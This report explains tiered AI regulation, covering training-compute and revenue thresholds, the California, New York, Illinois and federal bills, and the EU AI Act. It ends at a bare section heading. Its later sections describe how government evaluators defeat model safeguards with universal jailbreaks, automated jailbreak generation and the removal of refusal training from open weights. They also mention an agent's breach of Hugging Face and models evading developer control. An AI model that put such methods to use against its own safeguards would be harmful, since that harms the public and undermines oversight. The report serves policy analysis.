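# Tiered regulation of high-capability AI models: access controls, model security, transparency and incident reporting

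## What tiered regulation of AI models is

Under tiered regulation of AI models, legislators sort models and the companies that build them into tiers, each with its own legal duties. Most developers fall below the lowest tier and have no duties under such a law. A few companies with the most capable models have the heaviest duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind since 2025, and a bill before the US Congress would apply the approach nationwide.

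Take two developers. One is a small firm whose model translates Portuguese into English and does nothing else. The other earns billions of dollars a year, and its model answers questions on almost any subject, writes software, and can also find a flaw in somebody else's software and write the code to exploit it. Models with that last skill already exist: Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, reports that some have exploited software flaws that were previously unknown. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, let only selected organisations use their newest models, so as to speed up security repairs, according to Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*

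Under California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the translation firm has no duties, because the act covers only general-purpose models trained with an enormous amount of computing. The large company must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and the plan must cover how it protects an unreleased model from theft. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. It must report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act lets the company decide who may use the flaw-finding skill, and requires it only to describe its precautions and publish any general restrictions on use.

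A start-up that trained an equally large model on modest revenue would fall between the two. It would publish a shorter report, including details such as the release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents, but it would not have to write the risk plan. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has three such levels. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from one of the bill's two lead sponsors, describes them as cumulative: every developer of a frontier model publishes reports on its models and reports incidents, large developers add a published risk plan and a yearly independent audit, and the very largest add continuous assessment by an outside body that the government licenses.

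Tiers are partly meant to limit the burden of regulation. In SB 53, the California legislature said it wanted to track risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that those smaller companies' models might eventually pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation might then be needed.

### The terms these laws use

SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) use the same wording to define a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The translation model does not meet this definition because it has only one purpose.

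A frontier model is a foundation model among the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify change from year to year. Sexton counted seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Legislators need a fixed threshold, and the US laws base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A processor performing a million billion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that number, so developers run many thousands of processors at once. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the original run.

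Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, and a copy works as well as the original. Users of a hosted model send their requests to the provider's servers and never receive the weights, so the provider can watch for abuse and withdraw the service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs.

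SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than one billion dollars of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that people could readily find elsewhere.

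Suppose a criminal asks the flaw-finding model for an exploit and then launches the attack himself. On a plain reading, SB 53's definition does not cover the harm, because a human directed the conduct. The FRONTIER Act's definition probably does, because it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model might help with.

### Rules for uses, licences and liability

Lawmakers can also regulate AI in other ways, and they often combine approaches. Some rules apply to particular uses of a system, whatever its size. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lists hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement among its high-risk uses. A small model that ranks job applicants falls under those rules, but the flaw-finding model does not if a company uses it to check its own website.

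Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the best-known objection to relying on such rules alone in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that gave the tiered approach much of its present shape. They thought rules for particular sectors were valuable but incomplete. A regulator can identify and supervise the companies that run power grids, but general-purpose models also reach criminals and hostile governments, who do not register with regulators. That leaves the developer as the point of control. Sexton points out that rules for frontier models, in turn, do little about scams, deepfakes or discrimination by less capable systems. For those harms he prefers laws that hold the person who commits them responsible, such as the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent. The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule, and the FRONTIER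 Act would leave state rules on the use of AI in force.

A licensing system requires a developer to get the government's permission before it acts. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a government could require a licence for wide release, as it does for medicines, which companies may sell only after testing. It could also require one for development itself, for which they cited experimental aircraft and the US programme that registers laboratories holding dangerous pathogens. They considered this earlier point because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because companies often use a model internally for some time before the public sees it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report before or at release, but no official has to approve the release. A legislature could still require a licence in the top tier of a tiered system. Anderljung and colleagues would have reserved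 licences for the highest-risk activities, and in 2023 they thought that licensing the models of the day might burden developers more than the risk justified.

Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court decides who must pay for it. The duties in a tiered law apply whether or not anyone has been hurt, and they produce records that a court could later use. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned liability only in a footnote, observing that it is easier to impose on the maker of a narrow dangerous model, whose state of mind is clearer, than on the maker of a general one. Some advocates want all of these tools together. In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for mandatory incident reports, a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy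 Roundup*).

### The 2023 proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Some of them therefore worked for companies that the proposed rules would cover, and the paper warns that regulation can increase the power of incumbents. It singles out frontier models because of three problems that, in its authors' view, set them apart from other software.

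Developers do not know in advance what a new model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared fairly suddenly in larger models. The paper acknowledges that other researchers dispute this reading of the data, but its argument does not rest on it alone, because abilities also grow after release. Users found that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and a model can do more with a calculator or a search engine than it can alone. The paper therefore defines frontier models as those that *could* have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, since a rule that required proof of danger would take effect only after the model was already in use.

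Once a model is in use, its developer cannot fully control what people do with it. Users have found prompts, known as jailbreaks, that make a model ignore its safeguards. Many skills are also equally useful for good and bad purposes. The ability to write persuasive copy helps both companies and propagandists, and the developer cannot know during training which of them will use the model.

Models also spread quickly. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. One example in the paper is LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and offered only to researchers who applied for the weights. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Reproducing a model took longer, but was still fast compared with passing legislation. About two years after DeepMind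 announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, another group had reproduced it and released its own version openly.

The proposal left out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Researchers had shown that a drug-discovery system could identify more than 40,000 candidate poisons when told to look for toxicity. Anderljung and colleagues thought targeted laws suited such tools better, because their builders intend or at least foresee the harm. A model's place in their scheme therefore depends on both its generality and how much damage it could do.

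"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three building blocks. Experts from inside and outside the industry would write and update safety standards through a standing process. Regulators would get information about development through registration, mandatory disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. Governments would secure compliance through measures that could range from voluntary certification, through fines, to licences. The paper predicted that self-regulation would not be enough. It also acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute.

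### The laws that followed

Governments took up parts of this programme over the next three years.

- On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.
- On 1 August 2024 the EU's AI Act entered into force, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. They require technical documentation and summaries of training data, Sexton explains, with cybersecurity and reporting duties for models that pose a "systemic risk".
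- On 29 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the later SB 53.
- On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.
- On 27 March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk (2026) describes it as a two-tiered law.
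- On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315. Legislators largely modelled it on the California and New York laws, but it is the first state AI law to require independent audits, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).
- On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was still reworking in late November.

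The debate over these laws is mainly about four duties. Access controls determine who may use a model or one of its capabilities. Model security protects the weights and the systems that hold them from theft and tampering. Capability transparency means telling the public or a regulator what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks remain. Incident reporting means telling the authorities when something goes wrong.

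Legislators must also decide when to impose these rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) contrasts slow lawmaking with fast-moving technology, and notes that the AI accord six technology executives signed with Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Ziosi described the same dilemma in 2026: legislating too early may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 was an attempt to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence about their models, which legislators could then use to write later rules.

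## How to decide which models and developers carry heavier duties

Legislators writing a tiered law must first decide which models and companies belong in each tier. The condition that places them there is called the trigger. A trigger can miss a dangerous model or burden a developer whose model is harmless. Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous models but also burdens more developers of harmless ones, so no threshold avoids both errors.

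### What each trigger measures

Most laws on frontier models start with training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins. Revenue measures a company's size, and so its ability to pay for testing and audits. Because revenue is a poor guide to the model itself, some bills also use the company's spending on AI development as a criterion.

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, such as find and exploit flaws in widely used software without human help. A law can also use the number of users, which indicates how many people a failure could affect but isn't known until after release. Finally, a legislature can let a regulator designate individual models, usually with a list of criteria to consider. The regulator can then include models that no formula covers, but developers are less certain of their duties.

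President Biden's 2023 executive order combined several of these ideas. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that its main definition covered large, broadly trained models that were good at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model met this definition even if safeguards stopped users from accessing the dangerous ability. Applying the definition took judgement, so the order also set a simple numerical test until the Department of Commerce wrote a detailed one. That test covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The state laws later adopted the 10^26 threshold but not the lower one for biology.

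### The thresholds in the main laws

| Law | Which models it covers | Which developers have heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk"; the act presumes this above 10^25 operations | Providers of those models, whatever their revenue |
| California SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California |
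| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower than the American one, and it works differently because passing it only creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a model poses that risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than those, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a 2026 critique of fixed thresholds.

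The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as subject to the heavier duties, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the act lists seven criteria for that decision, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. In the three American states, only models that pass the compute threshold can face the heavier duties.

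The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, along with some smaller models derived from larger ones, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended text, printed by the New York State Senate (2026), replaced these criteria with California's definitions. It also exempts academic research, MultiState reports. Illinois uses nearly the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

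Under these state laws, revenue matters only if a company has trained a frontier model. A bank with $50 billion in revenue and no such model has no duties under them. The laws combine a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, so a company cannot leave the upper tier by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary that sells nothing.

However, a revenue test can miss a company that has raised a lot of money from investors but has no customers yet. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, raised this objection to an earlier federal draft, which had a revenue threshold even for its lowest tier. Its example was SSI, an AI laboratory that investors had valued at $32 billion. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue threshold for its lowest tier, so such a company would have to publish reports and disclose incidents as soon as it started training a frontier model.

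The bill's spending test only partly closes the gap, although the essay credits it with closing it, because the two upper tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI but had no revenue would still not have to publish a risk plan or undergo a yearly audit. It would enter the "large" tier once its revenue over three years passed $50 million, long before it reached California's threshold of $500 million in one year.

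The bill is broader than its supporters say. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin presented it as a measure for the handful of companies with the most powerful models, with coverage tied to substantial investment in research. That description fits the upper tiers, but the lowest tier would include a start-up that trained one model above 10^26 operations, however little it had spent. The thresholds may change in Trahan's revision. She had released only a summary of it by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

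Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses only financial thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system if training cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The bill followed a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent running on OpenAI's models, one of which was unreleased. A model that a company keeps to itself earns nothing from customers, so it would fall outside the bill.

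### Working out a model's training compute

Developers and outside analysts commonly estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

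The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half the American one.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so training them takes much less computation. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the American one. If a law counted total parameters instead, Kimi K2 would appear more than twice as large as Llama 3.1.

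A government can check such an estimate against the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a processor once common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice, because processors rarely run at full speed. The company that rents out the processors can confirm how many ran and for how long without learning anything about the model's design.

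The formula covers only the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text from a large data set. Developers then train the model further, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act count the compute used in this later training, and a recital to the EU's act recommends counting it. Heim and Koessler would leave it out. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance applies to the main run, and that later training usually uses only around 1% as much compute. They also argue that other companies may modify a model many times, so nobody could keep the total up to date.

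The argument that later training stages are small has weakened. By mid-2025, industry observers put them at 10 to 20% of all training compute, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations in the main run and later training accounts for 20% of the total, bringing it to about 1.06 × 10^26. SB 53 covers this model, while a rule with the same threshold that counted only the main run would not.

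Other counting questions are harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a run that crashed. A model that kept learning from its users would never have a final total. The EU's recital counts the computing used to generate artificial data, but the American definitions do not mention it. A developer close to the threshold has a reason to choose the method that gives the lower total, and a regulator has to audit its training records to find out whether it did.

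The rules also have to specify who counts as the developer when one company trains a model and another modifies it. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On a plain reading, a small firm that downloads a frontier model and modifies it with little compute is not a frontier developer. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated the modified version as a separate covered model only if the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

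### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and the compute needed for that ability falls threefold every year. After about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), another developer could produce an equally dangerous model with 10^25 operations, far below the American threshold. This would take about 1.3 years if the compute needed fell sixfold a year, and about 3.3 years if it fell twofold.

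These rates are assumptions, and the true rate is hard to estimate because the savings come from many sources. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By that measure, a model trained with 10^25 operations might perform like an unimproved model trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, a range that spans the American threshold.

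The largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, by Heim and Koessler's figures. At that rate, a threshold set at ten times the largest existing run would be reached in about 1.7 years. No model had passed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025.

More such models are expected. Sexton cites May 2025 projections from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, that 239 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030 and 357 will exceed 10^25. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which advises companies on the Illinois law, uses similar figures, including about 30 models above the threshold by 2027.

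Maldonado regards this growth as a defect because legislators meant to cover a handful of systems. Whether it is a defect depends on the law's purpose. If legislators want to watch for abilities that no earlier model had, they can drop older models once testing has shown them to be harmless. But a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after better models surpass it. Heim and Koessler, who accept both considerations, would lower a threshold as training becomes more efficient and raise it if the models above it prove to pose little risk or if too many small developers come under it.

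Dollar thresholds also become outdated as computing prices change. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $150 million this year and the price of computing then halves. An identical run would cost $75 million and fall below a $100 million threshold, although the model would be just as capable. The California legislature accepted this effect when it revised SB 1047. An early version covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, to catch newer, more efficient models. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature dropped that clause and required a training cost above $100 million in addition to the compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the bill had originally guarded against missing capable models as its threshold aged, and that the change made it guard against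 covering cheap ones instead.

Someone therefore has to update the thresholds. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training if the law covers them, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. New York's regulator will include any recommended changes in its yearly reports from 2028.

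The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in training efficiency, yet those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* asks the sponsors to reverse the rule so that the compute threshold can be lowered.

In the United States, giving a regulator more freedom carries legal risk. A statute is slow to change but hard to challenge in court. An agency can rewrite its own definition more quickly, but it needs authority from Congress, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made agency rules more vulnerable to challenge. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and they expect explicit permission from Congress for rules of major economic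 or political importance.

### Hard cases

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, can preserve many of the large model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses its answers to train a new, small model with 2 × 10^24. SB 53 probably counts only the 2 × 10^24 operations towards the small model's total, and so would not cover the small model. If the company had instead compressed the large model, the compressed version would probably keep the large model's total.

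New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final version does not. The European Commission could designate a distilled model as posing systemic risk. A revenue test would not extend coverage to distilled models, because even a large developer's risk plan under SB 53 has to cover only its frontier models. A law that regulated all of a company's AI work would cover a distilled model if the large model's developer had made it, but not if a small competitor had made it from the large model's published answers.

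Computation at the time of use causes a similar problem. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and that it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such models also do better with more time to reason, but the computing they use to answer questions does not count towards the statutory total. Nor does the law add up the totals of a hundred small models working together on one task. A capability trigger would catch all these cases, which a compute trigger can miss, provided that the testers gave the model as much time as a determined attacker would.

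A specialised biology model might help to design a dangerous virus and do nothing else. The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it, because it would probably fall far below their threshold of 10^26 operations and they apply only to foundation models, which are designed for general use. The EU's tier for systemic risk is also limited to general-purpose models. Biden's order, which is no longer in force, would have covered it at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Heim and Koessler think that other rules can deal with some of these low-compute dangers. A legislature could also add a separate biology threshold, but this might burden medical researchers whose models are harmless.

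Finally, suppose a retailer with $20 billion in revenue spends $400 million on a general-purpose model for its shopping assistant. The model passes 10^26 operations, but tests find that it provides no useful information about weapons or hacking. SB 53 puts the retailer in the upper tier because of its total revenue. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest, since it has spent less than $1 billion on AI. In Europe the retailer could present its test results and try to rebut the presumption of risk. A firm of this size can afford a risk plan it does not need. The greater burden may fall on the regulator, whose few technical experts would have to spend some of their time on this model.

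### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the most developed case for a training compute threshold. They would use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to measure how dangerous a model is. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm through misuse or failure. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the threshold will generally get a weaker model. Because compute costs money, the threshold also spares small companies without requiring a check of their finances.

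A model that exceeds the threshold would undergo testing, and the results would determine which protections it needs. Heim and Koessler allow for precautionary measures in the meantime if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. The American state laws roughly follow this pattern, since exceeding 10^26 operations triggers duties to publish and report but not a ban on release.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, describes how such a filter could work over time. A government sets the threshold just above the current generation of models and tests each model that exceeds it. If the new generation turns out to be safe, the government raises the threshold and waits for the next one.

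The main objection to using compute as a filter is that it no longer tracks ability well enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that o1 and its successors broke the assumption that dangerous abilities come mainly from large training runs. They add that no research had shown catastrophic risk to become likely at 10^26 operations. Transformer responds by proposing a wider filter that counts reinforcement learning or even the compute used to answer questions, or that covers any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. But a developer could not know in advance how much compute customers would use, and comparing performance requires the testing that the filter was supposed to limit.

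Transformer also limits its claim to the first appearance of a dangerous ability. The filter then only has to catch the most advanced models, which have usually been the most expensive. It is much less suited to catching cheaper models that gain the same ability a year or two later.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would assign heavier duties according to the company that builds a model, rather than the model itself. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development towards broadly capable AI. They estimated that only five to ten firms in the United States were building frontier systems, and expected this list to change much more slowly than the models do. Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper.

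Some supporters of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare the developers to banks. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. Regulators supervise banks themselves because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Some AI risks likewise come from the company's conduct, and a rule about the properties of individual models would miss them. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, which a foreign government could then use to build a powerful model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models that are each fairly safe might become dangerous together, if one can act independently and the other knows how to make a pathogen.

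A spending trigger can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. A firm that distils a leading model, or adapts an open-weight one, may spend only a few million dollars and fall far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that the newest and most serious risks arise at the frontier, where development costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that a high threshold directs scarce government expertise there. This is reasonable for the first model with a new ability, but it leaves the small developer unregulated. How much that matters depends on how far cheap and openly available models lag behind the leading ones.

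The two kinds of trigger can also be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a law in which a model's properties bring the company under regulation, and the duties then cover all the company's activities. SB 53 partly does this. A company above the revenue threshold that trains a frontier model must have internal governance rules and manage the risks of its own use of the model. But these duties apply only to its frontier models, not to its smaller models or secret methods.

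### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability trigger comes closest to what legislators worry about. It would cover the distilled model and the biology model and exempt the retailer. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and size or on an evaluation of its actual risks. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly in consultation with industry.

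A capability trigger requires testing, though, and Transformer argues that testing every new model would ruin start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models that obviously pose no such risk. The trigger also takes effect late, because a model must be at least partly trained before anyone can test it, and by then a thief could already have stolen it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. The tests are also imperfect.

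Combining the triggers answers most of these objections. If compute or spending determines who must test, a company cannot avoid regulation by not testing its models, and small developers do not have to test. Capability test results then determine which protections each model needs. This approach still misses a dangerous model below the compute or spending threshold, unless a regulator can designate it, as the European Commission can.

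American law already contains a version of this second stage. SB 53 requires each large developer to define the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to explain how it will respond when a model reaches them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so two developers with equally capable models can disagree about whether extra protections are necessary. The FRONTIER Act would also let companies choose their thresholds, but the Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for their risk plans, including the section on thresholds.

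## When wide availability or weak safeguards raise the risk

A capability test measures what a model can do for a skilled and determined user. How much harm the model causes also depends on how many people can use it and what stops them from misusing it. Capability, availability and safeguard strength can vary separately.

How available a model is depends on whether the company keeps it for its own staff, admits selected organisations, sells access to anyone, or publishes the weights. It also depends on cost, since a free download is little use to someone who cannot afford the processors to run it. That obstacle tends to be temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match the performance of the best models within a year.

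Safeguard strength is how much effort a user needs to get harmful help from a model despite the developer's precautions. The same model may have strong safeguards for questions about pathogens but weak ones for questions about hacking.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models do equally well on every test of hacking skill. One is hosted, with strong filters and staff who watch for abuse, while the other can be downloaded by anyone. Suppose also that a thousand people want help attacking a hospital.

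Suppose 1,000 attackers try to misuse each of two models with the same test score, one hosted and one downloadable. On the hosted model, filters stop 980 of them and the provider notices and bans 15 of the remaining 20, so five get sustained help. On the downloadable model, 700 lack the skill to remove the safeguards and 300 succeed. In this invented example, the downloadable model helps sixty times as many attackers. The gap could also widen, because one of the 300 could publish an altered copy for the other 700 to use.

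Wide availability and weak safeguards raise the risk only if a model has a dangerous ability. A model that could only translate Portuguese would not help anyone attack a hospital, however weak its safeguards.

Hosted models can also have weak safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both hosted models. The providers can fix such weaknesses once they know about them.

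### What changes when a developer releases the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban abusers, strengthen its filters or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, often easily.

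A developer cannot correct a mistake in a model once its weights are public. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in March, and in May a researcher discovers that the model is much better at designing attacks when it has the right software tools. The provider of a hosted model could block that use the same day. The company that published the weights can only warn people and release a safer version, which nobody has to adopt.

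Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can add its own filters. An organisation that runs the model itself takes over that work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and testing among the organisation's tasks. Criminals who run the model themselves will not take these precautions, even though a careful bank would.

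### How evaluators measure safeguards

AISI, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced models, measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how many hours experts posing as attackers need to find a strong universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as strong only if the resulting answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the time this took varied widely. In tests of biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one and more than seven hours to jailbreak the other, about 40 times as long. The faster attack used a publicly known weakness, while the slower attack required a new one. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and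 AISI often found it much easier to get harmful answers on other subjects.

A legislature cannot assume that more capable models have stronger safeguards. When AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

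A refusal rate based on single requests can be misleading, because attackers try again. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, then:

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5

This gives a p of about 7%, so a safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts would fail about half the time against someone who tries ten times, and 97% of the time against someone who tries fifty times. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why monitoring matters. A provider can ban a customer after the fifth suspicious request, but it can't track attempts on a downloaded copy.

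Expert hours are also an imperfect measure of a safeguard's strength because attackers may be able to automate the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that once took an expert a day to defeat may offer much less protection against automated attacks.

Evaluators have found much weaker safeguards in recent open-weight models. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, and reported that the safeguards hardly hindered its work. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it set. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

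The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that users who run any open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model does on such tests.

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, against the leading American models. CAISI (2026) explains that the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3 scored well below the American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from the public version of a model with a higher capability score.

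### Marginal risk

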